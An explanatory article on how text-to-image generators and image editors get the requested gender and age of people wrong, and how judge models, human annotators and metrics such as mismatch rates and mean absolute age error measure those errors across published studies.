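# Gender and age errors in AI-generated images of people, and how to measure them

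## What counts as getting a generated person's gender or age wrong?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's GPT Image are well-known examples. Advertisers, news outlets and textbook publishers use these pictures, many of which show people. A prompt can specify a person's gender and age, but the picture does not always match. A prompt for a man sometimes produces a woman, and a prompt for a 60-year-old can produce a face that looks years too young.

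Measuring how often these errors happen takes thousands of pictures, more than most research teams want to check by hand. They usually have a second model, the judge, label each picture with a gender or an age. Judges also make mistakes, which can't be told apart from the generator's mistakes in the final score. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

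Many current generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures and adjusts a neural network until it can predict the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Generation then runs the other way. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The program fills a grid with random noise, which on a screen would look like television static. A number, the seed, fixes which noise it is.
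3. The network takes the noisy grid together with the encoded prompt and predicts the noise. The program removes a little of it.
4. Step 3 repeats until a clean picture remains.

The encoded prompt goes into the network at every step, so "man" and "60-year-old" can influence the picture all the way through. A technique named classifier-free guidance strengthens that influence. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and one with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and the program combines them:

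$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is above 1, the program exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, and the pictures become somewhat less varied. Aboulalaâ notes that without guidance, pictures tend to match their prompts only loosely. The same prompt with a new seed gives a new picture, so a single error is weak evidence about a generator, and its accuracy has to be a rate over many pictures.

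Diffusion models form coarse structure first and then refine it into fine detail (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025), and a person's gender appears early in this process. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined when each part of a picture of a person settles. In the four generators studied, the layout formed in the first 10 to 20% of steps, and the requested gender became recognisable at about the same time. The researchers then ran the early steps on a prompt for one gender and the remaining steps on a prompt for the other. In three of the four generators, the gender in the second prompt appeared in only 50 to 81% of pictures. In the fourth, PixArt-Σ, gender forms later. A picture that starts out showing a woman is evidently hard to turn into a picture of a man, and nothing in the basic procedure compares the finished face with the prompt.

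Other generators work differently. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) also covers flow-matching models, which start from noise too but need fewer steps, and autoregressive models, which build the image piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before it. Image editors are similar to generators, but they start from an existing picture and alter it according to a written instruction.

### What a judge does

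Any model that interprets an image for evaluation can serve as a judge. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a varied set of seven. FairFace and MiVOLO are classifiers built to predict a person's gender from an image. Face++ is a commercial service. BLIP-2 is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and can answer questions about a picture. The other three are CLIP and two of its variants.

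CLIP scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. To classify gender with it, a researcher supplies candidate phrases, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". CLIP turns the picture and each phrase into a vector, and the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's becomes the label. With a vision-language model, the researcher instead asks a question in plain words. For example, in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked BLIP-2, "Does the person look like a male or a female?"

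That question does not allow the answer "can't tell", and neither does a choice between two phrases, since one of them will score higher even for a picture of somebody's back. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, two annotators reviewed 6,000 generated images and could not determine a gender in 12.48% of them, on average across three generators, because the picture showed several people, nobody, or no visible face. An automatic judge may return a label for such a picture anyway. *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of social biases in image generators, lets its judge answer "unknown", tries again when it does, and skips the picture if the answer stays the same.

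A reward model is a looser measure that gives a picture one score for quality, human preference or match to the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make and use these models. The training data for PickScore, for example, came from a web app whose users typed prompts and chose the picture they liked better. VQAScore is instead the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. Developers use reward scores to compare generators, filter pictures, pick the best of several attempts, and train generators further.

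Reward models do not score gender and age separately. The annotators whose rankings were used to build one of these models, HPS, prioritized image quality over match to the prompt. A better-looking image that shows the wrong gender or age could therefore rank above one that gets both right.

### Wrong pictures, wrong readings and lopsided defaults

If a user asks for a picture of a man working as a nurse and the generator produces a picture of a woman, it has got the person's gender wrong. Anyone can see the error by comparing the picture with the prompt.

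If the picture does show a man but the judge returns "woman", the error is the judge's, not the generator's. *Seeing The Words* (2025), a study of AI-generated biblical art, gives an example. In a Last Supper generated by Midjourney, the software used as the judge found twelve people instead of thirteen and misclassified three of them as female. Anyone relying on that output would have wrongly concluded that Midjourney had drawn three women.

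If the prompt just asks for "a nurse" and every picture shows a woman, the distribution is skewed, but no single picture is wrong, because the prompt left the gender open. The skew only shows up over many pictures. Luo and colleagues call this implicit generative bias. They use the term explicit generative bias for cases where a generator systematically departs from a sex, race or age that the prompt names. Using the word "bias" for both probably makes them easier to confuse.

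Neutral prompts ask for a person without naming gender or age, and the resulting images can be heavily skewed. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, collected 1,600 pictures from each of two commercial generators with prompts like "a person, photorealistic". A face classifier labelled 70.6% of the people from GPT Image 1.5 as men and 93.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women. When the prompt was "someone", however, 72.5% of the people GPT Image drew were labelled women. The average estimated age was 31.7 years for GPT Image and 26.5 for Gemini. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited eight other generators and also found gender skews in opposite directions, and all eight heavily overproduced people aged 20 to 39. The largest of these studies, by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), is *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image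 Generative Models*, which covered about 2.3 million images from 3,217 neutral prompts. These figures don't measure whether a generator would draw a 60-year-old man if someone asked for one.

Zhao and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL with prompts for 83 occupations, generating ten pictures per prompt. When the prompt named a gender, BLIP-2 classified 2.35% of the pictures as the other gender. When the prompt said only "a person", the more common gender made up, on average, about 83% of the pictures for each occupation. Having only ten pictures per prompt inflates this average, since even a generator that chose gender at random with equal odds would score about 62%. A generator can therefore have strong gender defaults and still mostly follow prompts that name a gender.

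However, a generator's default can lead to an error if it influences the picture early enough. In another experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the early steps on a neutral prompt and named the gender only afterwards. The share of pictures with the requested gender fell by 9 to 11 percentage points, because the person the generator draws by default was often not of the requested gender.

### Checking a person who does not exist

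Behind a photograph of a real person there is someone to ask. The Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits that Abdel Magid and colleagues used, records the gender that each sitter reported, and a real sitter also has a date of birth. The nurse in a generated picture has neither. Nobody sat for the picture, so the question of how old he really is has no answer. *Stereotype-Free Classification of Fictitious Faces* (2020) made this point about an earlier generation of models: for their output there is no ground truth, meaning no label that a study can treat as correct because it records a fact about the person. (Whether anyone should read gender from looks at all, even for real people, is a dispute of its own.)

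The only evidence of a generated person's gender or age is the wording of the prompt and the impression the picture makes on viewers. Perceived gender and apparent age are the gender and age that viewers assign to the person from appearance. In *A Friendly Face* (2023), annotators chose the category in which the person "would likely be perceived", and they could also answer that the person looked gender-neutral or that the picture gave no information. Prompted age is the age stated in the prompt. Each prompt in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) stated one age, one gender and one nationality, and the prompts covered 30 different ages between 10 and 78.

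The prompt is the standard for the generator, which is supposed to draw what the user asked for. The judge is supposed to report what the picture shows, so its standard is the viewers' impression. Scoring the judge against the prompt would penalize it for correctly answering "woman" when the user asked for a man and the generator drew a woman.

For gender, the basic measure is the wrong-gender rate, the share of images whose perceived gender differs from the gender named in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call it the mismatch rate. If 100 requests for a man produce 96 men and 4 women, the rate is 4%. It should be calculated separately for requests for men and for women, because an average of the two can hide that a generator makes most of its errors on requests for one gender.

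Age errors have both a size and a direction. Signed age error is the estimated age minus the prompted age, so a positive number means that the person looks too old. If the prompt asks for a 60-year-old and two pictures are estimated at 70 and 50, the signed errors are +10 and −10. They average to zero, which would suggest no age error. The mean absolute error, which ignores the sign, is 10 years.

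Judging an age also requires a tolerance, and some studies have used a very wide one. Luo and colleagues sort people into young (up to 30), middle-aged (31 to 60) and elderly (60 and over). A prompted age of 60 fits both of the last two groups. If 60 counts as middle-aged, a nurse who looks 35 would be marked correct for a prompt that asked for a 60-year-old nurse.

### One nurse, four outcomes

For the prompt "a 60-year-old man working as a nurse", we first consider only gender and assume that viewers agree on the gender of the person in each picture.

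| Viewers see | The judge returns | Score | Is the score correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man | man | pass | yes |
| a man | woman | fail | no, the picture was right |
| a woman | woman | fail | yes |
| a woman | man | pass | no, the picture was wrong |

Two of the four scores are false. Misreading a man as a woman raises the wrong-gender rate, while misreading a woman as a man lowers it. If both errors happen about equally often, the reported rate can be roughly right even though many individual scores are wrong.

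The false pass is harder to catch than the false failure. A careful researcher might recheck the failures by hand and find the man whom the judge misread, but has less reason to recheck the successes, which include the woman whom the judge took for a man.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that ordinary pictures from their four generators show the requested gender in 97.4 to 100% of cases, as judged by CLIP. These figures measure how often CLIP's label matched the prompt, so they may count some wrong pictures as right and some right pictures as wrong. Some generators also use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, so a generator and a judge might share a weakness and make errors on the same pictures.

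Age works the same way, except that the generator's and the judge's errors can cancel within a single picture. Suppose the requested age is 60, the nurse looks 45 to viewers, and the judge overestimates his age by 15 years. The judge's estimate is then 60, so the signed age error is zero even though the face looks 15 years too young. If the nurse instead looks 60 and the judge estimates 45, the measured error is −15 years, all of it due to the judge.

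## How often do image models draw the wrong gender?

When a prompt asks for a photograph of one adult in a named job, image generators draw the wrong gender in 0 to 6% of pictures, according to the automatic judges that most researchers use. In the one study below where people counted the errors, the rate was about 25%, but that figure comes from five prompts that were probably among the most error-prone. Hardly any studies publish separate rates for men and women, so it is much harder to say how often a generator draws a woman when asked for a man than how often it gets the gender wrong overall.

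### One person in one job

Researchers usually write two prompts for each occupation on a list, one with "a man" and one with "a woman". Zhao and colleagues used 83 occupations and generated 1,660 pictures with each model. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) drew the wrong gender in 2.35% of them, or about 39 pictures. CoDi, a model that converts between text, images and other kinds of data, did so in 5.54%, or about 92 pictures.

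Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, used the same 83 occupations and the same sentence, asked BLIP-2 the same question, and got lower rates. Chakraborty and colleagues chose 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%). They scored 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women from each generator.

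| Generator | Requested gender missing | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.84% | Wu and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 2.6% | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.78% | Wu and colleagues |
| SDXL | 2.35% | Zhao and colleagues |
| SDXL | 0% | Wu and colleagues |
| CoDi | 5.54% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1, PixArt-Σ | 0% | Chakraborty and colleagues |

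SDXL made 39 errors in one study and none in the other, which is too big a difference to be chance. Differences in the guidance scale, the number of steps or the version of the judge might explain it. A difference of two percentage points between generators therefore means little if the rates come from different papers, even when the designs look identical.

The zero error rates for the newer generators also depend on which model classified the pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute their figures to CLIP in the main text, but in the supplement they attribute them to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model that could answer masculine, feminine or indeterminate. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the two models' overall rates differ by at most 1.1 points. The researchers also showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 a sample of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, including 200 ordinary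 pictures of women and 200 of men. It never classified any of these as the opposite gender, but it labelled 13% of the women unclear, compared with 1% of the men.

Those 13% could count as failures, since a recruiter who asked for a woman engineer might well reject a picture of someone whose gender viewers can't make out. The failure rate for women on Stable Diffusion 3.5 would then be 13% rather than zero. But nobody checked these pictures by hand, so Claude may just have been more cautious than Gemini.

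This is one of the few results that separate the two genders, and the women came out less clearly. Similarly, Wu and colleagues describe the error rate for men on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as already relatively low, and credit their method with lowering the rate for women. More of that generator's errors therefore seem to have been women drawn as men.

### A gap without a direction

Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both combine the errors on men and women into one figure, the composite mismatch rate:

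$$MR_C = \sqrt{MR_O^2 + (MR_F - MR_M)^2}$$

$MR_O$ is the wrong-gender rate over all pictures, $MR_F$ the rate on requests for women and $MR_M$ the rate on requests for men. The second term penalises a generator that gets one gender wrong much more often than the other.

Because the composite squares the difference between the two error rates, it doesn't show which gender the generator gets wrong more often. Suppose a generator draws 10% of the requested men as women and makes no errors on requests for women. Its overall error rate is 5%, the gap is 10 points and the composite is 11.2. A generator with the opposite fault also scores 11.2. A generator that drew a woman every time would score 111.8, so the composite is not a share of pictures, despite its name.

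Zhao and colleagues publish the gap as well, but only as an absolute value. This still allows a partial reconstruction. Half of the pictures asked for each gender, so the overall rate is the average of the two separate rates, and each of them lies half the gap away from it. For SDXL the gap was 3.87 points, which gives about 4.3% for one gender and 0.4% for the other. For CoDi it was 3.94 points, giving 7.5% and 3.6%. Nearly all of SDXL's errors fell on one gender, and there is no way to tell which. (These are averages over repeated runs, so it need not even have been the same gender every time.)

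The same arithmetic explains the most extreme result in the paper. Zhao and colleagues compared debiasing methods, which alter a model's internal encodings so that neutral prompts give a more even mix of men and women. One of these, DeAR, trains a correction that removes the information a classifier could use to identify the person's gender. With DeAR, SDXL drew the wrong gender in 44.64% of pictures, and the gap between the error rates for men and women was 89.28 points. The gap is exactly twice the overall error rate, so SDXL must have got every request for one gender right and 89.28% of requests for the other wrong. About 95% of the pictures showed the same gender, whichever one the prompt named.

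The result was similar with neutral prompts. On average, 99.88% of the people drawn for each occupation were of one gender. A plausible explanation is that DeAR removed most of the difference between "man" and "woman" from the encoded prompt, so SDXL relied mostly on its default. This didn't happen with CoDi, where DeAR left the wrong-gender rate almost unchanged at 5.42%.

Another method, Prompt-Debias, did similar damage that was harder to detect. It raised the wrong-gender rate to 42.53% on SDXL and 41.99% on CoDi. A generator that ignored the gender word would be wrong 50% of the time. On neutral prompts, however, SDXL's skew barely changed, from 83.25% to 82.77%. Testing only neutral prompts would therefore have shown almost no effect, even though SDXL had nearly stopped following the word "man" or "woman".

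Two other debiasing methods, SFID and Zhao and colleagues' own SPD, instead lowered SDXL's wrong-gender rate, to 0.84% and 0.78% respectively.

### What the first steps decide

Chakraborty and colleagues switched the prompt from one gender to the other partway through generation. Their results help explain how a generator can fail to draw the requested gender even when most of the steps follow the right prompt. On FLUX.1, they switched after only 6 of 28 steps, yet the second prompt's gender appeared in just 50% of pictures. It appeared in 71% on Stable Diffusion 2.0, with the switch after 20 of 50 steps, and in 81% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with the switch after 10 of 28.

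Gender appears early in the generation process, which explains this result. At every step, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the finished picture, and the researchers decoded these predictions and looked for the requested gender. On FLUX.1, the gender was recognisable in 90% of the predictions after about 11% of the steps. The other two generators needed 21 to 26% of the steps to reach the same level. In all three, a man or a woman was usually visible before the handover, and the later picture kept 77 to 81% of the first person's layout.

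PixArt-Σ needed about 35% of its steps before the gender was recognisable, and after a handover at step 8 of 20 it produced the requested gender 100% of the time. But in the same paper's test of an existing method that follows one fixed gender for the same number of early steps, PixArt-Σ kept the requested gender in only 79.8% of pictures. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so PixArt-Σ may be less of an exception than the 100% suggests.

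In the paper's example, a prompt for a man comes first, and the woman requested next often fails to appear. The paper gives no separate rate for the reverse order, so we can't conclude that either change is harder than the other.

In ordinary use the same prompt steers every step, so the steps don't conflict, which fits the very low error rates above. The risk comes from methods that change the early steps. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, meant to make generators show men and women doing a job in the same way, averages the predictions for "man" and "woman" in the first steps and then follows the actual request. It kept the requested gender in 95 to 100% of pictures, far better than choosing one gender, but it did worse in some cases. On Stable Diffusion 2.0 the rate for veterinarians fell from 100% to 84%, and in one FLUX.1 picture of a nurse the requested man was no longer recognisable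 as a man. The share of women whose gender Claude called unclear also rose, from 13% to 21%.

### Requests that go against the usual picture

All the prompts so far ask for a photograph of one person. A harder prompt might name two people of different genders, put a man in a job that people associate with women, or give him long hair. There is much less evidence on prompts like these.

*The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) is the best-known study of images of two people. It tested DALL-E 3 with prompts for pairs such as a CEO and an assistant, where one job is stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female. Over 74% of the pictures followed the stereotype. However, the prompts named the jobs but not the genders, so following the stereotype was not an error, and the study has no wrong-gender rate.

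Wan and Chang show that adding a second person to an image can change the gender of the first. In stereotypically male jobs, about 35% of the people DALL-E 3 drew were men when they appeared alone, compared with about 75% when they appeared next to someone in a stereotypically female job. This raised the stereotype score, the share of people who match the stereotype minus the share who don't, from −30 to about +50. For stereotypically female jobs, the score changed little, from 50 to 45. Given a prompt for a female CEO and a male assistant, the generator would have to overcome this tendency, and it could also fail by drawing one man and one woman but swapping their jobs. None of the studies discussed here measured how often either happens.

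Two-person pictures are also harder to judge. Wan and Chang relied mainly on human annotators and compared two automatic judges with them. BLIP, an earlier relative of BLIP-2, had almost no agreement with the human labels, while the face classifier FairFace agreed well. This is probably because a question about "the person" has no clear answer when there are two, but a face classifier labels each face separately. Wan and Chang left Stable Diffusion 2 out of this evaluation because most of its pictures didn't contain two people.

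Chakraborty and colleagues again provide the most useful evidence on men in jobs associated with women. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ drew the requested gender 100% of the time, as judged by a model, and the occupations tested included nurse, housekeeper, receptionist and hairdresser. Sometimes the generator changed the job to suit a man, for example by placing a male hairdresser in a barbershop. The result can't be extended to Stable Diffusion 2.0, because 2.6% of its pictures didn't show the requested gender and the paper doesn't report how many of those were requests for men.

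These wrong-gender studies haven't tested illustrations or long hair. Every prompt begins with some version of "a photo of" or "a realistic photograph of", and none specifies a hairstyle. Explicitly requesting a man with long hair would be a good test, because many viewers associate long hair with women.

There is also no wrong-gender rate for the commercial generators of 2026. Chakraborty and colleagues say they did not cover them. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) includes 100 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five jobs, but it reports the share of men rather than error rates. Of the 20 nurses, 7 were men. This is a rough estimate of how often the generator draws a nurse as a man by default, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

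### When an editor changes the person in a photograph

Someone who asks an image editor to change a person's clothes or setting presumably wants the person's gender and age to stay the same. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. It used 84 photographs of real people, one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands from the twenties to over 70. Three open-weight editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) applied 20 instructions to each photograph, which produced 5,040 edited portraits. None of the instructions mentioned gender. Half gave the person a job, such as senior executive or housekeeper, and the others involved disability, ageing or hardship.

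Two vision-language models compared each portrait with its source and scored the change in gender from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the same gender, 3 an androgynous shift, 4 clear features of the opposite gender and 5 a complete change. The average was 1.41 for FLUX.2-dev, 1.28 for Step1X-Edit and 1.20 for Qwen-Image-Edit. Seo and colleagues don't report how many portraits changed gender outright, but the averages limit how many could have. At most 14% of portraits from FLUX.2-dev and 7% from Qwen-Image-Edit can have scored 4 or 5, and the real shares are lower if there were any milder changes.

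Human raters scored the change slightly higher than the models did. On a sample of 500 portraits, with three raters each, the human averages were 1.50, 1.49 and 1.34, compared with 1.41, 1.37 and 1.27 from the models. Both sets of scores combine men who became more feminine with women who became more masculine, because the score records only the amount of change. The study could have reported the two groups separately, since it used equal numbers of male and female sources.

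On the age scale, a score of 3 means the person's apparent age stayed within five years of the original, 2 means the person looks 5 to 15 years younger, and 4 means the person looks older. The average scores were 2.89 for FLUX.2-dev, 3.00 for Step1X-Edit and 2.94 for Qwen-Image-Edit, and the human raters' averages on the smaller sample ranged from 2.97 to 3.09. Judging by these averages alone, the editors seem to have hardly changed anyone's apparent age.

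However, one of the 20 instructions asked the editor to show the person thirty years later. Those portraits should score 5, which raises the average. If they all did, the other 19 instructions would average about 2.8 for FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit and 2.9 for Step1X-Edit. That could mean roughly one portrait in five (for 2.8) or one in ten (for 2.9) looked 5 to 15 years younger and none looked older. The published averages would then hide a mild drift towards youth. (Generators also tend to draw women younger than men.) Faces made younger and faces made older could also cancel out within an average, and the paper doesn't break the age scores down by the age or gender of the person in the source image, so a large effect on, say, women over 60 could go unnoticed.

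Seo and colleagues then tried a remedy. A vision-language model described the person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features such as wrinkles or glasses, and they put this description in front of the instruction. On FLUX.2-dev it reduced the gender-change score in every racial group:

- by 0.89 points for Black people and 0.76 for Indian people
- by 0.64 for Latino, 0.52 for Southeast Asian and 0.48 for Middle Eastern people
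- by 0.31 for East Asian and 0.04 for White people

The sizes of these reductions can't be right as they stand. They average 0.52 points, but FLUX.2-dev started from an average of 1.41 on a scale that begins at 1, so its average could fall by at most 0.41. Perhaps the figures come from a subset of portraits with more change to begin with. The direction is more credible, because human raters also saw less change in people's identity with the descriptions. However, the score for carrying out the requested edit fell by 0.43 points on average. The descriptions also deliberately avoided words like "man" and "woman", so the experiment doesn't show whether telling the editor that the person is a man would be enough.

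In a supplementary test, Seo and colleagues gave FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit pairs of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, together with 50 sentences about people at work. The results matched the job's gender stereotype in 84% of cases for FLUX.2-dev and 86% for Qwen-Image-Edit. These rates are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they appear, because about 40 of the 50 sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype, such as "her" in a sentence about a nurse. An editor that draws a woman for that sentence may just be following the text. To separate the effect of the stereotype from that of the pronoun, the test would need the same sentences with the pronouns reversed.

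Image-editing models sometimes preserve the person but fail to show the requested job. When asked to turn a White man in his sixties into a housekeeper, one of the models left him in his professional clothes. A benchmark that checked only for gender would have counted this edit as a success, because his gender hadn't changed.

### Men drawn as women

The only wrong-gender counts made by people come from *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 in its original form and with four debiasing methods. It used prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" for 34 occupations and generated 100 pictures from each prompt. Three annotators checked pictures from the five prompts on which the original generator had the lowest CLIP scores: a male electrical engineer, a female photographer, a male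 professor, a male dentist and a male football player.

Of the original generator's 500 pictures, 75.4% showed the right gender, so 123 were wrong. Lian and colleagues don't break this down by prompt. But only one of the five prompts asked for a woman, and it accounts for 100 pictures. Even if every one of those showed a man, at least 23 of the errors must be men drawn as women. The same subtraction works for the debiased versions:

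| Version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Wrong, out of 500 | Men drawn as women, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 123 | at least 23 |
| With the method of Lian and colleagues | 127 | at least 27 |
| With SFID | 164 | at least 64 |
| With Orth-Cali | 217 | at least 117 |
| With Orth-Proj | 233 | at least 133 |

On these prompts, the original generator therefore drew a requested man as a woman between 6% and 31% of the time. With Orth-Proj, the rate was at least 33%. The original generator might not have drawn any requested women as men, since all 123 of its errors could have been on the four prompts for men.

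These rates are much higher than those from automatic judges, partly because of the choice of prompts. A picture of the wrong gender probably gets a lower CLIP score, so choosing the five lowest-scoring prompts would tend to select those with the most gender errors. But even if the other 29 prompts produced no errors, the rate over all 34 would be 3.6%, more than four times the 0.78% that Wu and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with BLIP-2. The wording also differed ("a male doctor" rather than "a man who works as a doctor"), as did the occupations, so BLIP-2's judgments don't necessarily explain the remaining gap.

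The prompts should have been easy for the original generator, because for each occupation Lian and colleagues named the gender it already drew more often. They did this because debiasing methods tend to overcorrect, and a generator that has learned to draw more women as doctors may have trouble drawing a man. Choosing prompts this way makes sense for testing the debiased versions, but it makes the original's frequent failures to draw a male dentist or professor more surprising. The prompts for nurses and housekeepers named a woman, so the test never covered men in those jobs.

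The three annotators could answer male, female or unsure. If any of them was unsure or they disagreed, Lian and colleagues generated new pictures until all three agreed. This makes the labels reliable, but it removes people of ambiguous gender from the results, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. If a generator produced 80 men, 10 women and 10 people of unclear gender in response to 100 requests for a man, a user would get a man 80% of the time. After the unclear pictures were replaced, the reported accuracy would be about 89%.

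The direct evidence that an unmodified generator draws women when asked for men consists of between 23 and 123 pictures, all made by one generator released in 2022 from prompts for four jobs. In contrast, Chakraborty and colleagues found practically no errors in 3,000 pictures of men from three newer generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ), but they checked the pictures only with models.

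## How closely does a generated face match the requested age?

Faces from three openly available generators, all from 2024 or earlier, look on average three to five years older or younger than the age in the prompt, according to automatic age estimators. Between 5% and 10% of faces from FLUX.1 look more than 11 years off. A request for a 60-year-old gives a clearly older face than a request for a 30-year-old, but asking for 38 instead of 32 may change very little. When the prompt gives no age, generators almost always make women look younger than men.

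### 12,960 requests for a selfie

The most detailed test is *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, by Novikov, Vranka and colleagues. They wrote 12,960 prompts such as "Photorealistic selfie photo of a 32-year-old Canadian male", covering 212 nationalities and 30 ages from 10 to 78. Each age had 432 prompts, half for men and half for women, so most combinations of age, gender and nationality had just one prompt. The test can therefore measure how well a generator draws 60-year-olds in general, but it has too few prompts to measure how well one draws 60-year-old women from Peru.

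Three generators ran every prompt: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Epic Realism, a community-made version of SDXL. Two models, MiVOLO and JAM, then estimated ages from the 38,880 pictures. MiVOLO is publicly available. JAM is proprietary, and three of the paper's four authors helped build it.

| Generator | Mean absolute error (MiVOLO) | Mean absolute error (JAM) | Correlation (MiVOLO) | Correlation (JAM) |
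|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Realism | 2.99 years | 3.52 years | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.89 years | 3.58 years | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.26 years | 4.68 years | 0.959 | 0.965 |

These errors include the estimators' mistakes as well as the generators'.

The two estimators give different results for the same pictures. Epic Realism is almost a year more accurate than Stable Diffusion 3.5 when measured with MiVOLO, but the two are practically tied when measured with JAM. The difference between the estimators also changes direction, with MiVOLO giving higher errors than JAM for two generators and a lower one for Epic Realism. No people estimated the ages, so we can't tell which estimator is closer to what people see.

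Novikov and colleagues used only JAM for most of their detailed results, because its estimates aligned more consistently with the generated images. This reason is questionable, since some of the faces must look older or younger than requested, and a good estimator's results for those faces should differ from the requested age.

They also counted the pictures whose estimated age was more than 11 years from the prompted age, such as a 60-year-old who looks 48 or 72. With JAM, 2 to 3% of the pictures from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked more than 11 years too young, and 3 to 5% looked more than 11 years too old. In total, that is roughly 650 to 1,040 pictures per generator. Many of these faces were stylised or ambiguous.

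MiVOLO detected more of these large errors. For FLUX, the paper reports a share of more than 8 to 10% "on either side of the prompt age", which could mean the two directions combined or each one separately. The combined reading fits the other results better. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 6.73 years. If the errors followed a bell curve of that width, about 10% would exceed 11 years in the two directions combined.

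### Thirty-two or thirty-eight

A correlation above 0.95 sounds like precise control. But with ages from 10 to 78, it mostly reflects the fact that the children look younger than the pensioners. Within single decades, the correlations for FLUX are much lower:

| Prompted age | Mean absolute error (JAM) | Correlation (JAM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 4.80 years | 0.83 |
| 20–29 | not published | 0.38 |
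| 30–39 | not published | 0.20 |
| 40–49 | 5.55 years | 0.65 |
| 50–59 | 5.80 years | 0.51 |
| 70–79 | 3.67 years | 0.02 |

Some of this drop is just arithmetic. Suppose that each estimated age is the prompted age plus a random error. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the prompted ages and $\sigma$ that of the errors. For ages spread evenly from 10 to 78, $s$ is about 19.6 years, and an error of 5.3 years gives a correlation of 0.965, the same as JAM's figure for FLUX. Within one decade, $s$ is only about 3 years. The same errors then give a correlation of about 0.5.

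FLUX's correlation of 0.38 for people in their twenties is somewhat lower than the arithmetic predicts, and its 0.20 for people in their thirties is much lower. At 0.20, the prompted age accounts for only 4% of the variation in estimated age.

The mean absolute error can also be misleading. FLUX's lowest published error is for people in their seventies, where the correlation is close to zero. A generator that drew the same 74-year-old for every prompt between 70 and 78 would be only about two years off on average. FLUX may have one standard look for people of this age, or JAM may be unable to tell a 71-year-old from a 77-year-old. Novikov and colleagues suspect that visible signs of ageing change less at older ages.

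For teenagers, by contrast, FLUX's correlation between requested and apparent age is high, so older teenagers do look older than younger ones, but the average error is still almost five years. Most of the errors are probably in the same direction. If the faces look too old, a request for a 16-year-old would typically produce someone who looks 20 or 21.

The other two generators were less accurate for older ages. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was off by 1.92 years for teenagers and by 4.2 to 4.4 years for people in their thirties and forties. From 50 onwards, its errors grew and its correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.32. Epic Realism had correlations of 0.70 to 0.78 up to the forties, but it was off by 7.69 years for people in their seventies, the largest error in any age group. Its correlation for people in their seventies was still 0.50, so the errors were fairly consistent. A user might be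 able to compensate by asking for a different age, but the paper doesn't report whether these faces look too old or too young.

Novikov and colleagues report that, according to JAM, men in FLUX's images looked 2.18 years too old on average and women 0.66 years too old. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, men looked 0.26 years too young and women 1.10 years too young. Relative to the requested age, women therefore looked younger than men by about 1.5 years with FLUX and 0.8 years with Stable Diffusion 3.5. With Epic Realism, people looked too young by about 2 years when the prompt named an African nationality and 2.6 years when it named an Asian one, and often looked too old when it named a North American one.

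These averages are small compared with the typical error of four or five years, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the gender difference may come from JAM, which is more accurate for men than for women. Novikov and colleagues say that such differences are larger in generated pictures than in real photographs, which would suggest that the generators contribute to them, but they give no figures for the photographs.

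### Better generators, no new age scores

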